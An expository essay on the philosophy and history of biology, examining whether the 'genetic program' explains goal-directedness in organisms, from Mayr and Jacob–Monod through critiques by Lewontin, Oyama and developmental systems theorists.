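# Critiques of the genetic program as an explanation of goal-directed organisms

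## Purpose in organisms and how an egg becomes an animal

Organisms develop and behave in ways that very reliably lead to particular results. A sea turtle's egg, if it develops at all, becomes a sea turtle. Decades later that turtle, if she is female, comes ashore to lay eggs of her own. *The Occasional Evolutionist II*, an article from the National Center for Science Education in the United States, describes how females on Heron Island, off the coast of Australia, spend hours digging a pit above the high-tide mark, lay 60 to 100 eggs, take another 20 to 30 minutes to cover them and return to the sea. They repeat this about every two weeks for three months. The embryo has no concept of the adult it will become, and the mother may well have none of the hatchlings her eggs will produce. What makes such processes goal-directed if nothing foresees the goal?

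From the 1960s on, many biologists explained the goal-directedness of organisms by the genetic program, a set of instructions in an organism's DNA that directs its development and behavior. Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, gave the best-known version of this explanation. From the 1980s, a number of philosophers, biologists and historians of science attacked it, arguing that the genome (all of an organism's DNA) contains no such program. Both sides assume familiarity with some old vocabulary about purpose and some basic biology of the egg.

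### Describing an end without making it a cause

Teleology is the explanation of something by the purpose it serves, as in the claim that the heart beats in order to move the blood. Greek philosophy had two versions of it. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman imposes order on the world from outside. Aristotle invoked no craftsman and held that an animal has the parts it has because its way of life requires them. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, illustrates the contrast with a knife, which has an extrinsic purpose because its maker or user gives it one. An organism appears to have an intrinsic purpose, since its own activity tends toward its growth, survival and reproduction.

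Intrinsic purpose raises a difficulty about time. A turtle crawls up the beach to lay eggs, but the laying cannot cause the crawl because it has not happened yet. Human action avoids this difficulty because a person pictures the goal beforehand, and that picture causes the action. An embryo has no such picture, so anyone who says that the adult explains the embryo's growth seems to need either a cause that works backward in time or a mind that planned the growth.

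The theologian William Paley attributed purpose in organisms to a designing mind. He held that God gave birds wings to fly and humans kidneys to regulate the composition of the blood. The evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala credits Darwin with the causal explanation that made such a designer unnecessary. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants help their bearers leave more offspring than others do. Over many generations those variants spread, and organisms come to have parts and habits that suit their way of life, though nobody planned them. This explains why there are turtles that nest on beaches, but not yet what happens inside a turtle or an egg.

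Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist best known for his work on biological clocks, took up the remaining problem of language in a 1958 chapter on adaptation and behavior. Biologists had for a while been willing to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay its eggs. Pittendrigh thought they were mistaken in supposing that to describe a mechanism as end-directed is to claim that the end causes what happens. He suggested the word "teleonomic" for all end-directed systems, to make it plain that such a description "does not carry a commitment to Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle" (quoted in Hennig 2011, *Teleonomy*). An efficient cause is a cause in the everyday sense, something that brings an event about. As Hennig points out, Aristotle himself kept final and efficient causes apart, so the label "Aristotelian" is unfair to him, but Pittendrigh's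 distinction does not depend on it.

Engineers had made the distinction easier to accept. Pittendrigh counted the recent construction of "end-seeking automata" among the developments that made talk of ends respectable again, and he told Mayr in a letter that a 1943 paper on purpose by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had strongly affected his thinking. A homing torpedo, for example, steers toward a ship by repeatedly correcting its course. Every cause in this process comes before its effect, so one can describe the torpedo by its target without supposing that the future collision moves the rudder.

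Pittendrigh's proposal does not require a program. A system is teleonomic in his sense if it is end-directed, whatever makes it so. He thought that living organization needs a further explanation, and as a second step he looked for it in the information that natural selection has accumulated in the genotype, the organism's genetic makeup. On Nahas's reading, Pittendrigh held that an observer can recognize that a feature serves an immediate end, such as getting food or escaping, just by watching, without knowing the feature's history.

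Mayr later restricted "teleonomic" to processes that owe their goal-directedness to the operation of a program. Hennig objects that this builds an explanation into the description of the thing to be explained. If "teleonomic" means "program-driven", nobody can discover a teleonomic process that runs without a program, because such a process wouldn't count as teleonomic. In *The Misappropriation of Teleonomy* (1987), Nicholas Thompson had made a broader complaint against every attempt to tie the word to a particular explanatory system, whether natural selection or cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems). He argued that each attempt takes away the independent means of identifying which processes are goal-directed. The complaint seems right, because a definition that assumes a program can't be used to find out whether organisms need one to be goal-directed.

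It is less clear how much of an organism's purpose an observer can see just by watching. The psychologist Floyd Allport, who had used "teleonomic" in much the same way as early as 1937, wanted to admit only ends that lie within the act itself, and Hennig develops this into a test. A woman who chops wood to get firewood is already making firewood. If she chops it because she wants a fire, she is not yet making one, and a bystander cannot see that end in the chopping. The test gives an awkward result for Pittendrigh's turtle, which is not yet laying eggs as she crawls up the sand. Counting the crawl as part of nesting might avoid this, but only by relying on what turtles usually do next. Philosophers still disagree about whether statements that attribute goals to organisms are literally true, an anthropomorphic bias or a useful heuristic, the three options that *Goal attributions in biology*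 compares.

### Where an animal's form comes from

The egg is a harder case than the nesting turtle, because the goal of its development is a body that cannot be found in the egg. Before the twentieth century, naturalists had two main explanations of where that body comes from.

Preformationism is the view that the organism's form is already present in the egg or the sperm. Many naturalists of the late seventeenth and eighteenth centuries took this literally and believed that a tiny animal only had to unfold and grow. Some placed it in the egg and others in the sperm, and in 1694 Nicolaas Hartsoeker published a drawing of a little man crouching in a sperm's head. The view appealed to people who believed in a mechanical universe because it spared them from explaining how matter could organize itself without guidance. But it also implied that each miniature contained the miniatures of its own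 offspring, so that every later generation had been nested inside the first organisms since the Creation.

Epigenesis is the view that form arises step by step during development, from material that does not have it at the start. (Epigenetics is the study of changes in gene activity that leave the DNA sequence unaltered, a different subject.) Aristotle had accepted epigenesis after opening hens' eggs at successive stages. In the 1760s Caspar Friedrich Wolff found that a chick's gut begins as a flat sheet, which then folds into a tube, so there is no small gut to enlarge. Wolff could attribute the folding only to an "essential force" that organizes the embryo. His side described development correctly without identifying its cause, while preformationists could not find under the microscope the definite structure they believed was in the germ.

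In 1891, Hans Driesch made the problem harder to resolve by shaking apart the cells of two-cell sea urchin embryos. Many of the separated cells grew into complete but smaller larvae, which would not have happened if each cell had contained a preformed half of an animal. An embryo that can make up for losing half its material looks very much as though it has a goal. Driesch came to believe that no machine could do this, because half a machine is not a smaller whole one. He proposed a non-physical ordering agent, which he called entelechy. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) dismissed all such ideas, remarking that naming an unknown factor does not explain anything.

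By then molecular biologists were working out what the germ does contain. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, whose order differs from gene to gene. To use a gene, the cell copies it into a similar molecule, RNA. For most well-known genes, molecular machinery then moves along the RNA and joins amino acids into a chain, one for every three bases. The chain folds into a protein. Proteins speed up chemical reactions, give the cell its shape and carry signals. The genetic code, in the strict sense, is the table that pairs each triplet of bases with an amino acid. It specifies the order of amino acids in a protein, but not the form of a flipper or an animal's walk up the beach.

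Nearly every cell in an animal's body has the same DNA. A nerve cell differs from a liver cell because different genes are active in it. Gene regulation is the control of this activity. Certain proteins attach to the DNA near a gene and raise or lower the rate at which the cell copies that gene into RNA. These proteins are themselves the products of genes, which other proteins regulate in turn, so the proteins already in a cell affect which genes are active next.

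An animal's development depends on what the egg contains besides DNA. A fertilized egg has a nucleus with DNA from both parents, surrounded by cytoplasm, the rest of the cell's contents, which comes almost entirely from the mother. The cytoplasm includes the machinery for making proteins, without which the DNA would do nothing. It also includes maternal RNA and proteins, often unevenly distributed. A fruit fly mother deposits RNA from a gene named *bicoid* at one end of the egg. The resulting protein is most concentrated at that end, and the head forms there. If the mother has no working copy of the gene, her embryos fail to make a head, even when they have inherited a working copy from their father.

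As the egg divides, its daughter cells may receive different shares of this material. They also touch different neighbors and receive different chemical signals from them. Different genes become active, so the cells make different proteins, which change the signals the cells send out. Through this process, called cell differentiation, cells become muscle, nerve, skin and other types, and they usually keep their type when they divide. Some of the influences come from outside the embryo. In sea turtles, the temperature of the sand around the nest determines a hatchling's sex, with warmer sand producing females.

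The epigenesists won the argument about visible form, since the egg contains no miniature turtle. But parents do pass something to their offspring with great fidelity, and it affects what develops. In warm sand, a turtle's egg becomes a turtle and a lizard's egg becomes a lizard. Preformationism could therefore be revived without the miniature, as the claim that the germ contains *information* that specifies the adult, wholly or chiefly in its DNA. Much of the quarrel over the genetic program is about whether this claim accurately summarizes molecular biology or restates the old doctrine in newer words.

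### How a process works and why it evolved

People who argue about what directs an organism may be asking different questions, and most biologists still separate those questions using a distinction from Mayr's 1961 paper. Mayr asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August, and he gave four answers. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain stimuli, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays. The days had shortened below a certain length, which made the bird ready to migrate. Finally, a cold air mass came through that day.

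Mayr called the shortening days, the cold and the bird's bodily response to them proximate causes, which explain how the process works now. The lack of winter food and the inherited disposition are ultimate causes, which explain why the process evolved. He thought biologists had argued needlessly by treating the two kinds of cause as competing explanations, and he quoted an example. Earlier writers explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Jacques Loeb replied that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpoles, which could not live on land, can make them grow legs. Both explanations can be right, since the thyroid is part of how legs grow and life on land may be why frogs have them.

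An ultimate explanation of a trait depends on the trait's actual evolutionary history, which its present usefulness doesn't reliably reveal. For example, turtles dig their nests with their flippers. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the paleontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba would deny that digging in sand is a function of flippers, because they reserve "function" for what selection shaped a trait to do.

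The division is also less clean than the warbler example suggests. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, point out that migration is a convenient example because the bird's flight does not alter the seasons. Peahens, by contrast, select for the peacock's tail through their choice of mates, and their preference evolves along with the tail. Those choices depend partly on what each hen experienced while growing up, so how individuals develop belongs in the account of why the tail evolved. Any Darwinian can accept that what animals do affects which of them leave offspring. Laland and colleagues make the stronger claim that development can bias which variants arise and can alter the selection that acts on them, so an evolutionist who ignores it will sometimes get the history wrong. This is a reason to let the two kinds of explanation inform each other,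 though they remain distinct.

DNA is involved in both ultimate and proximate causes. Mayr listed the warbler's genetic constitution among the ultimate causes because it is the product of selection over thousands of generations. But DNA also takes part in what happens in each cell of an embryo, and that role is proximate. Natural selection can explain why turtles have the DNA they have without explaining how much of a turtle's development that DNA directs.

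Whether a program in the genome directs development is therefore a separate question from whether a process needs a program at all to be directed at an end. Answering no to the first would not settle the second, since the program might be spread over the whole egg, or end-directedness might come from something other than a program.

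## The program as the source of goal-directedness, 1958 to 1992

The idea that an organism's DNA contains a program first appeared in print in two papers of 1961. Mayr wrote one, and the French molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod wrote the other, a long review of their work on bacteria. Peluffo (2015) points out in *The “Genetic Program”* that neither paper cites the other or contains the exact phrase "genetic program". Mayr was trying to explain what makes a migrating bird goal-directed, while Jacob and Monod were trying to explain why a bacterium makes a certain enzyme only when there is something for the enzyme to digest.

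### Two papers and a borrowed word

Mayr argued that biologists may legitimately describe an individual as acting purposefully if it is "programmed", a word he openly borrowed from computing. His examples were a bird starting its migration and an insect selecting its host plant. He held that evolution cannot act purposefully because it is a historical process. In his scheme, the DNA of the fertilized egg controls the development of the nerves, sense organs and hormones, and so serves as the program for the animal's "behavior computer". He concluded that an animal, insofar as its actions depend on its genes, is exactly as purposive as a computer that responds appropriately to its inputs.

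Jacob and Monod used the word "program" in a short, speculative paragraph at the end of their paper. They wrote that the genome contains blueprints for individual proteins and also "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis and the means to control its execution". They did not mention teleology, but they were thinking about purpose at the time. That summer they gave a talk about "teleonomic mechanisms" in cells, and Monod had been writing about the problem in his private notebook since 1955.

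Peluffo doubts that the two papers were independent. Monod lectured in October 1958 at Harvard, where Mayr worked. The following summer he dictated a 180-page manuscript based on those lectures, *Cybernétique enzymatique*, which he never published. In it he already claimed that genes control when a cell makes its proteins, and he distinguished immediate from evolutionary origins in much the same way as Mayr, but he did not use the word "program". The two men also had friends in common, including the physicist turned biologist Max Delbrück. Yet Peluffo searched their archives and found no record of a meeting before 1961, so a shared origin remains a conjecture. He thinks the metaphor was very likely already in circulation. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had written of a "code-script" in the chromosomes that contains the whole pattern of an organism's future development.

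The three biologists may not have meant the same thing by "program". The historian Michel Morange has suggested that Jacob and Monod meant a program in the older sense of a schedule, like the sequence of steps that leads to a rocket launch. A schedule only lists events in order, while a computer program makes a machine carry them out. By 1970, though, Jacob was writing about the genetic program much as Mayr did. He remarked that biologists had long relied on teleology in secret, and that the concept of a program made it legitimate.

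### Why a bacterial switch looked like programming

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* looks purposeful in how it feeds on lactose, the sugar in milk. To live on lactose, it must make an enzyme that splits the sugar in two. A cell without lactose makes hardly any of this enzyme. When lactose becomes its only food, it makes about a thousand times as much, and it cuts production again when the sugar runs out.

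An older explanation was that lactose turned an inactive form of the enzyme into an active one. Monod's group found evidence against this by testing chemical relatives of lactose. Some of them triggered production very effectively even though the enzyme could not digest them. A cell exposed to one of these makes large amounts of an enzyme that does it no good. The enzyme's usefulness therefore can't trigger its production, and whatever detects the sugar must be separate from the enzyme that digests it.

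Jacob and Monod worked out how the parts fit together. The gene for the enzyme lies next to a gene for a protein that lets lactose into the cell. Beside them is a short stretch of DNA called the operator. Another gene, the regulator, codes for a protein called the repressor, which attaches to the operator and stops the cell from copying the neighboring genes into RNA. When lactose enters, the cell converts some of it into a closely related sugar that binds to the repressor. The repressor then changes shape and comes off the operator, and the cell starts to make the enzyme. As the enzyme uses up the lactose, the repressor returns to the operator and production falls. Jacob and Monod called a group of genes controlled by one operator an operon, and this one is the lac operon.

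An experiment that Jacob and Monod published with Arthur Pardee in 1959 gave strong evidence for a repressor. Bacteria can pass DNA to one another by mating. The three mated donors that had working regulator and enzyme genes to recipients in which both genes were defective, without adding lactose or a substitute. The recipients began to make the enzyme within minutes of receiving the genes, but stopped after about an hour unless the experimenters then added a lactose substitute. They probably stopped because the incoming regulator gene had by then filled the cell with its product. That product had to turn the enzyme gene off, and lactose had to work by disabling the product.

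Mutant bacteria showed that the regulator gene and the operator work differently. A cell with a defective regulator gene makes the enzyme all the time, but a working copy of the gene on a separate piece of DNA restores control, because the repressor it encodes can move through the cell. A defective operator also leaves the genes permanently on, but an intact operator on a separate piece of DNA does not help, because an operator affects only the genes attached to it.

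The regulator gene and the operator affect only whether and when the cell uses other genes, and do not directly help digest lactose. The arrangement can easily be written as a conditional instruction like those in a computer program: if lactose is present, make the enzyme, and otherwise do not. Both parts of the switch are stretches of DNA, so the instruction seemed to belong to the genome. A repressor could also act on another regulator gene, which would allow long chains of switches. Jacob and Monod suggested that this kind of regulation might explain how an embryo's cells come to differ while keeping the same DNA.

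However, the comparison is weaker here because a computer's program does not make the processor that runs it. The lac switch works only in a cell that already contains repressors and the machinery for copying DNA. It also needs a trace of the enzyme, which makes the sugar that removes the repressor. Jacob recognized this dependence. In a 1970 passage quoted by Rheinberger (2023), he called the program "inseparable from its realization", because only the products of the genetic message can interpret it. In 1979 he told a French television interviewer that a human embryo's 46 chromosomes contain the instructions for making a child, but not a miniature child. He added that biologists had no idea how these instructions produce the right molecules at the right time and place, or in what language the program is written. The lac operon had shown that genes can switch other genes, but it was still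 a hope that enough of these switches would add up to a program for making a child.

### What Mayr meant by a program

According to Nahas, Mayr declared the problem of teleology solved in 1974. His paper of that year still tied the word "teleonomic" to programs but applied it to processes and behavior. In 1961 he had applied it to systems, but he now thought that only something in motion can be directed at a goal. He revised the paper for a 1988 book, which Junger (1993) excerpts at length in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) gives his fullest account of what he meant by a program.

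Ernst Mayr defined a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program is material and exists before the process begins. It contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint. The goal may be a physiological function, the destination of a migration, the act that completes a behavior, or a structure such as the adult body toward which an embryo develops. On this account, the goal of a turtle's crawl up the beach is already encoded in the turtle and does not lie in the future.

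Mayr contrasted such processes with what he called teleomatic ones, which reach an end state just by following natural laws. A rock dropped into a well comes to rest at the bottom, a red-hot piece of iron cools to the temperature of its surroundings, and a river flows into the ocean. These processes stop when their potential runs out or they meet an obstacle, and it makes no sense to ask what they are for. Mayr also declined to call useful organs teleonomic, because a turtle's flipper is not itself moving toward a goal, even though the turtle uses it in carrying out goal-directed programs.

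Mayr distinguished several kinds of program. A closed program has its complete instructions in the DNA, and Mayr thought most instinctive behavior in insects was of this kind. An open program can incorporate information the animal acquires during its life. A newly hatched gosling, for example, will follow the first moving object it meets and treat it as its parent. The tendency to follow comes from the program, but experience determines which object the gosling follows. Mayr had earlier contrasted the gosling with the cowbird, which grows up in the nest of a sparrow or warbler. As soon as it is independent, it seeks out other young cowbirds, although it has never seen one.

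A somatic program is located in the body. When a turkey gobbler displays to a hen, a program in his nervous system, rather than the DNA in his cells, directly controls his movements. Mayr held that the genetic program gave the instructions for building this neuronal program, which then became independent. He even suggested that each stage of an embryo is a somatic program for the next stage. In his view, the embryos of land vertebrates still form gill arches because later development would fail if selection removed them.

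This last suggestion considerably weakened Mayr's 1982 claim that genetic programs control all manifestations of development and life. If the whole embryo at one stage is the program for the next, its DNA is only part of that program, and it is hard to distinguish a program from any bodily state that leads to another. The cell biologist E. B. Wilson, whom Mayr quoted as a forerunner, had attributed the orderly division of an egg to the "underlying organization of the egg", which is not obviously a reference to its genes. Mayr still gave DNA the controlling role by maintaining that it provides the original instructions, and later critics attacked this claim most.

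In Mayr's account, the program has four jobs:

1. It supplies a present cause. The turtle's program exists before she leaves the water, so nothing in the future has to act on her.
2. It specifies the goal. Laying eggs is what the crawl is for, and not merely what follows it, because the program contains that endpoint.
3. It separates organisms from stones. A turtle's egg and a falling stone both reach an end state, but only the egg has a program.
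4. It connects goal-directedness to natural selection. Selection favors programs whose endpoints help their bearers survive and reproduce, which explains why organisms have the goals they do.

Supplying a present cause is the easiest of these, since any material structure already in the egg could do it. Specifying the goal is much harder, because a cause can lead reliably to a result without containing a description of it. For example, a stone dropped into a well reliably falls to the bottom, though it contains no description of the bottom.

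Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, whose 1943 paper had influenced Pittendrigh, explained goal-seeking without a stored description of this kind. They attributed it to negative feedback, the repeated correction that keeps a homing torpedo on course for its ship. Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, notes that the 1943 paper does not use the notion of a program. Mayr acknowledged a great debt to the three but thought they had missed the crucial point. In the extracts that Junger copied out, he argued that feedback only makes goal-seeking more precise. He pointed out that the temperature of a house is determined by the person who sets the thermostat, not by the thermostat, and that a naval officer decides at which ship to release a torpedo. Mayr concluded that the mechanism that initiates the behavior is what matters. He claimed to have drawn on cybernetics, but Nahas argues that his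 teleonomy lacks the most distinctive features of cybernetics, and this seems right about feedback.

Mayr's examples of the thermostat and the torpedo don't support him very well, though, because people set their goals. Nobody sets an embryo's goal, so the program must somehow do it. Starting a process also doesn't explain how it recovers from a disturbance. When Driesch separated the cells of a sea urchin embryo, he was impressed that each could still form a whole larva. Mayr agreed that development is constantly in danger of going off course and that feedback devices bring it back. If those devices are the reason the embryo reliably reaches its usual end, it is hard to see why they should be of "minor consequence" to its goal-directedness.

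### Whether a falling stone has a program

Two philosophers questioned whether having a program distinguishes organisms from inanimate objects. In a 1982 book on teleology, Eve-Marie Engels pointed out that anyone who lets go of a stone can predict that it will fall. As Mayr reports her argument, the stone is therefore programmed to fall, and teleomatic and teleonomic processes do not differ. Ernest Nagel, who had his own theory of goal-directedness, made the same argument about radioactive decay in 1977, since the physical makeup of a uranium atom is material and exists before the atom decays.

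Mayr replied that predictability does not make a process programmed. If a stone fell in the mountains and killed a person, he wrote, Engels would have to say that the stone was "programmed" to kill. This reply is weak, because Engels could say that the stone was programmed to reach the ground and that the death was an accident. Mayr has to make the same distinction for organisms, since a turtle may crush a crab on her way up the beach without having a program for crushing crabs. The stone example shows that not every result of a process is its goal, whether or not the process has a program.

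Mayr had a better reply to the uranium example. All uranium decays according to the same laws, he argued, while programs are highly specific and often unique to an individual. A property inherent in every sample of a substance is therefore not a program, and even a large molecule is not a program merely because it has inherent properties. Mayr added that programs never violate natural laws, but that describing them without mentioning information or instruction leaves out what matters. He asked whether anyone could explain a computer strictly in terms of natural laws.

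Hulswit (1996), who defends the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of final causes, criticizes Mayr's distinction between teleomatic and teleonomic processes in *Teleology*. Hulswit points out that Mayr called teleomatic processes "automatic" to set them apart, but also described teleonomic processes as "strictly causal and mechanistic". A strictly mechanistic process is just as automatic as the fall of a stone. Hulswit then removes the words "coded or prearranged information" from Mayr's definition of a program, arguing that their meaning is not at all obvious. The remaining definition, something that controls a process and leads it toward a given end, also fits a law of nature.

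The point about automatic processes is correct. Removing "coded" is less fair, because Mayr's whole distinction depends on that word, but Hulswit is right that Mayr needed to explain it. The meaning is clear enough for proteins. Molecules in the cell match a triplet of bases to an amino acid, and with different molecules the same triplet could stand for a different amino acid. Nothing in a falling stone resembles this. But this code specifies a sequence of amino acids, and Mayr needed a sense in which DNA encodes a turtle's body or her journey to a beach. He could point to a real difference between organisms and stones, but he had not shown that the difference consists in an encoded goal.

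### Evidence for the program apart from the behavior

Mayr conceded that too little was known about the molecular basis of programs for behavior, such as a turtle's nesting, to say much more than that they are at least partly innate. The existence of a program, he wrote, "is inferred from its manifestations in the behavior or the activities" of its bearer. This threatens to make the explanation circular, since the turtle nests because she has a nesting program, and the evidence for the program is that she nests. In 1961 Mayr had rejected entelechy because naming an unknown factor does not explain anything, and his own account seems open to the same charge.

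Mayr came close to saying so himself in a 1991 letter to Jacob, which Peluffo found in the archives of the Institut Pasteur. He had just finished a piece on vitalism, and he told Jacob that most of what the vitalists wrote "makes perfectly good sense" if one replaces "entelechie" and similar terms with "genetic program". He presumably meant this as praise for the vitalists' observations. But if the terms are so easily interchangeable, "genetic program" served much the same purpose in those sentences as the words it replaced.

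It can be legitimate to infer an unseen cause from its effects. Geneticists inferred genes from breeding experiments long before anyone knew what they were made of. Jacob and Monod inferred the repressor from the behavior of mutants and mated cells, and other biologists isolated it in 1966. The inference was good because the repressor had consequences beyond what it was meant to explain. If it existed, for instance, a working regulator gene on a separate piece of DNA should restore control, and it did. Mayr's nesting program has no comparable consequences. He did not say what it consists of, or what a biologist would find if a turtle nested without one.

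Mayr's cowbird example gives his account more support. A young cowbird joins other cowbirds without having seen one, so it can't have learned what they look like. That is good evidence that the bird inherits something that affects which birds it seeks out. But an inherited response to a single sound or movement might produce the same behavior, so the example doesn't show that the bird inherits a set of instructions containing a picture of a cowbird. Mayr's account requires this stronger conclusion, since he holds that behavior is goal-directed because the program contains the goal.

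The definitions of "teleonomic" and "program" are also circular. A process is teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program, and a program is information that leads a process toward a goal. To decide whether something is a program, a biologist must already know which of its results are goals, and neither definition provides a way to tell.

### The origin of a program

Mayr also changed his mind about machines. In 1961 he counted a programmed computer among the individuals that can act purposefully. In 1974 he suggested extending "teleonomic" to human artifacts rigged to produce a wanted result, such as loaded dice. He withdrew the suggestion after criticism, and in 1992 he wrote that human artifacts "are only analogs" of teleonomic things and that truly teleonomic activities depend on having a program.

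That would be a good reason for excluding loaded dice, which have an off-center weight and no program, but not for excluding computers. Two pages later, Mayr asserted a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists, and said that a program's origin is "quite irrelevant for its definition". A chess computer has a program that existed before the game and leads it toward checkmate. If the program's origin is irrelevant, the computer's play should count as teleonomic even though people wrote the program.

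When the philosopher David Hull called Mayr's definition of "teleonomic" historical, Mayr insisted, in passages that Junger reproduced, that a program's history is completely irrelevant to analyzing how the process works. The program might have arisen by gradual selection, individual learning or even a single lucky mutation, and this was "quite immaterial" to classifying the process as teleonomic. His reply rules out the defense that origin, though irrelevant to whether something is a program, affects whether the process it controls is truly goal-directed.

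This reply weakens the connection between goal-directedness and natural selection. Mayr also wrote that selection produces each program and constantly adjusts it according to the value of the endpoint the program achieves. He can hold both views if selection explains why organisms have the programs they do, while the program alone makes a process goal-directed. That would fit his distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. But selection could then no longer determine which result of a process is its goal, because a program that arose yesterday by a lucky mutation would have a goal without any history of selection. The program alone would have to determine the goal, and how it does so is the part of his account that Mayr had explained least.

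Vitale suspects that the comparison with human design never went away. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow based their concept of purpose on people's awareness of their own voluntary activity and applied it to behavior. Mayr extended the idea of goal-directed behavior to the growth of an embryo, which Vitale says risks attributing some kind of intention to the embryo. Mayr avoided "purpose" and "intention" in his later work to keep human psychology out of biology, but his own wording supports Vitale's suspicion. He described the endpoint as "foreseen" in the program, which contains a "blueprint" and "instructions". A blueprint normally has one person who draws it and another who reads it. Natural selection can replace the first, but Mayr did not identify anything in the egg that could replace the second, unless it is the developing organism itself, whose construction the blueprint was supposed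 to explain.

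## Developmental systems theory, 1985 to 2001

At a 1982 symposium for the centenary of Darwin's death, a leading molecular biologist claimed that anyone with an organism's complete DNA sequence and a large enough computer could, in principle, compute the organism. The Harvard geneticist Richard Lewontin thought this was surely false. "An organism does not compute itself from its DNA", he wrote in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983). He argued that genes, environment, chance and the organism as a whole all take part in development at every moment from conception to death. Over the next two decades, others expanded this objection into developmental systems theory. They held that the unit of both development and evolution is the whole set of resources that together rebuild a life cycle in each generation.

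### Fly eyes and the inner plan

Lewontin pointed out that "development" originally meant the unrolling of a pattern already present, as it still does in photography. He could see why this picture attracted biologists, because a frog's egg always becomes a frog, even after severe disturbance. If an experimenter cuts the limb bud out of an amphibian embryo, separates its cells, presses them back into a lump and reimplants it, a normal leg will grow.

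He also thought geneticists had generalized from unusually simple cases. Mendel worked with garden varieties of pea in which a single gene made the difference between tall and short plants. When he studied a wild plant, *Hieracium*, he failed completely. Molecular biologists likewise concentrated on proteins, where a change in DNA has a clear and discrete effect, because they could not have worked out the machinery from messier cases.

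The relation between genes and traits is usually much messier, as fruit flies show. Normal flies develop about 1,100 light-receptor cells in each compound eye at 15°C, but only 750 at 30°C. Flies with the Ultrabar mutation have only about 100. The Infrabar mutation also reduces the number, but it responds to temperature in the opposite way, so which of the two mutants has more eye cells depends on how warm it was while they grew. The effect of a heat shock also depends on its timing. In some strains, a shock during one four-hour period changes the pattern of veins in the wing, while an earlier or later shock leaves the veins alone but may affect something else, such as the size of the eye. Lewontin concluded that biologists should study each genotype's norm of reaction, the range of outcomes it produces across environments, rather than an ideal organism that the genes are supposed to produce.

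A defender of the genetic program could accept all of this. A program may take temperature as an input, much as the lac operon responds to lactose, and Mayr's open programs left room for experience. Lewontin's evidence about chance is harder to reconcile with a program. The left and right sides of a fly have the same genes and, by any sensible definition, the same environment, since the pupa is only 2 or 3 millimeters long. Yet the two sides usually differ in their number of eye cells or large hairs, because a cell happened to divide a little early or late. The molecular biologist's computer would therefore get the fly wrong even if it were also given the temperature. Lewontin had refuted the claim that DNA fixes the organism, but a program can run on unreliable machinery, so DNA might still direct development without fixing every detail.

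### Oyama on where information comes from

Susan Oyama, a psychologist in New York, attacked this remaining possibility in her 1985 book *The Ontogeny of Information*. (Ontogeny is the development of an individual.) She thought both sides of the nature-nurture debate assumed that an organism's form exists before the organism does, as information, and then enters it from the genes or the surroundings. She considered this a version of preformationism, the old theory that an organism grows from a miniature of itself, with a description in place of the miniature.

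Oyama's alternative starts from the fact that a cause's effect depends on the state of the thing it acts on. The temperature of the sand affects a turtle embryo's sex only during part of its incubation, and it has no such effect on a chick. Likewise, the same gene may be active in a liver cell and silent in a nerve cell, and the same protein may have different effects in each. In both examples, the state of the embryo or cell results from earlier development, to which genes and surroundings both contributed. A gene's effect on the form of the body is therefore determined during development, and Oyama argued that the information is too. Saying that the information was in the DNA all along retrospectively attributes the result of many interacting causes to one of them.

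She was just as critical of the usual compromise, which assigns some of the information to the genes and the rest to the environment. Two sets of instructions are no less preformationist than one, and people who accept the compromise still ask which traits come from which set.

Oyama's argument applies more to some senses of "information" than to others. A word has meaning only in a language, but people still consider it meaningful before anyone hears it. Similarly, a geneticist could say that a gene carries information about eye color in normal flies under normal conditions. Oyama's argument allows this modest claim, but it counts against Mayr's view that DNA contains a blueprint of the goal, because a blueprint has to show the result before anyone builds it.

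Oyama's 1989 essay *Ontogeny and the Central Dogma* examined another reason biologists held on to the genetic program, the belief that an evolutionary perspective requires it. Many people reasoned that evolution is change in genes, so an evolved trait must be in the genes, so the genes must contain a program for it. Mayr's way of dividing up biology had encouraged this reasoning. According to *More on how and why* (Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues, 2013), it reinforced the picture of development as the unfolding of a genetic program, which implied that biologists could describe evolution adequately if they knew the genotypes and the selective environment. Oyama answered that selection needs offspring to resemble their parents reliably, but how the resemblance comes about makes no difference to selection. A turtle's offspring resemble her because they start with similar DNA in similar cytoplasm,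 and because she buried her eggs in suitably warm sand.

### The life cycle as the unit of evolution

The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray turned Oyama's criticism into a theory of evolution in their 1994 paper *Developmental Systems and Evolutionary Explanation*. They wanted to explain why form is so stable across generations without supposing that parents transmit a blueprint or program. *Development, Culture, and the Units of Inheritance* describes this goal as central to the theory. *Developmental Systems Theory* (2015), an encyclopedia article, traces the theory's name to a 1992 book on developmental psychology by Donald Ford and Richard Lerner.

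For Griffiths and Gray, a developmental system consists of the resources that interact to produce a life cycle and are reliably present again when the next one begins. Parents pass on some of these resources directly, including DNA and the cytoplasm of the egg. Other members of the species supply more. Mayr had used the young cowbird as an example of a closed program, but a male cowbird's song develops partly through the responses of female cowbirds, which do not sing. Other resources persist from one generation to the next. A male scrub jay may take over his father's territory, and some birds nest in tree holes that no bird made. Griffiths and Gray saw a basic similarity between building a nest, maintaining one that an earlier generation built, and living where nests occur naturally. In each case, evolution may explain how the nest comes to interact with everything else the young need.

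Developmental systems theorists did not count everything that affects an organism as part of its developmental system. People have thumbs because of what thumbs did for their ancestors, but a scar on someone's hand has no such explanation. The human developmental system therefore includes the causes that regularly produce thumbs but not the accident that left the scar.

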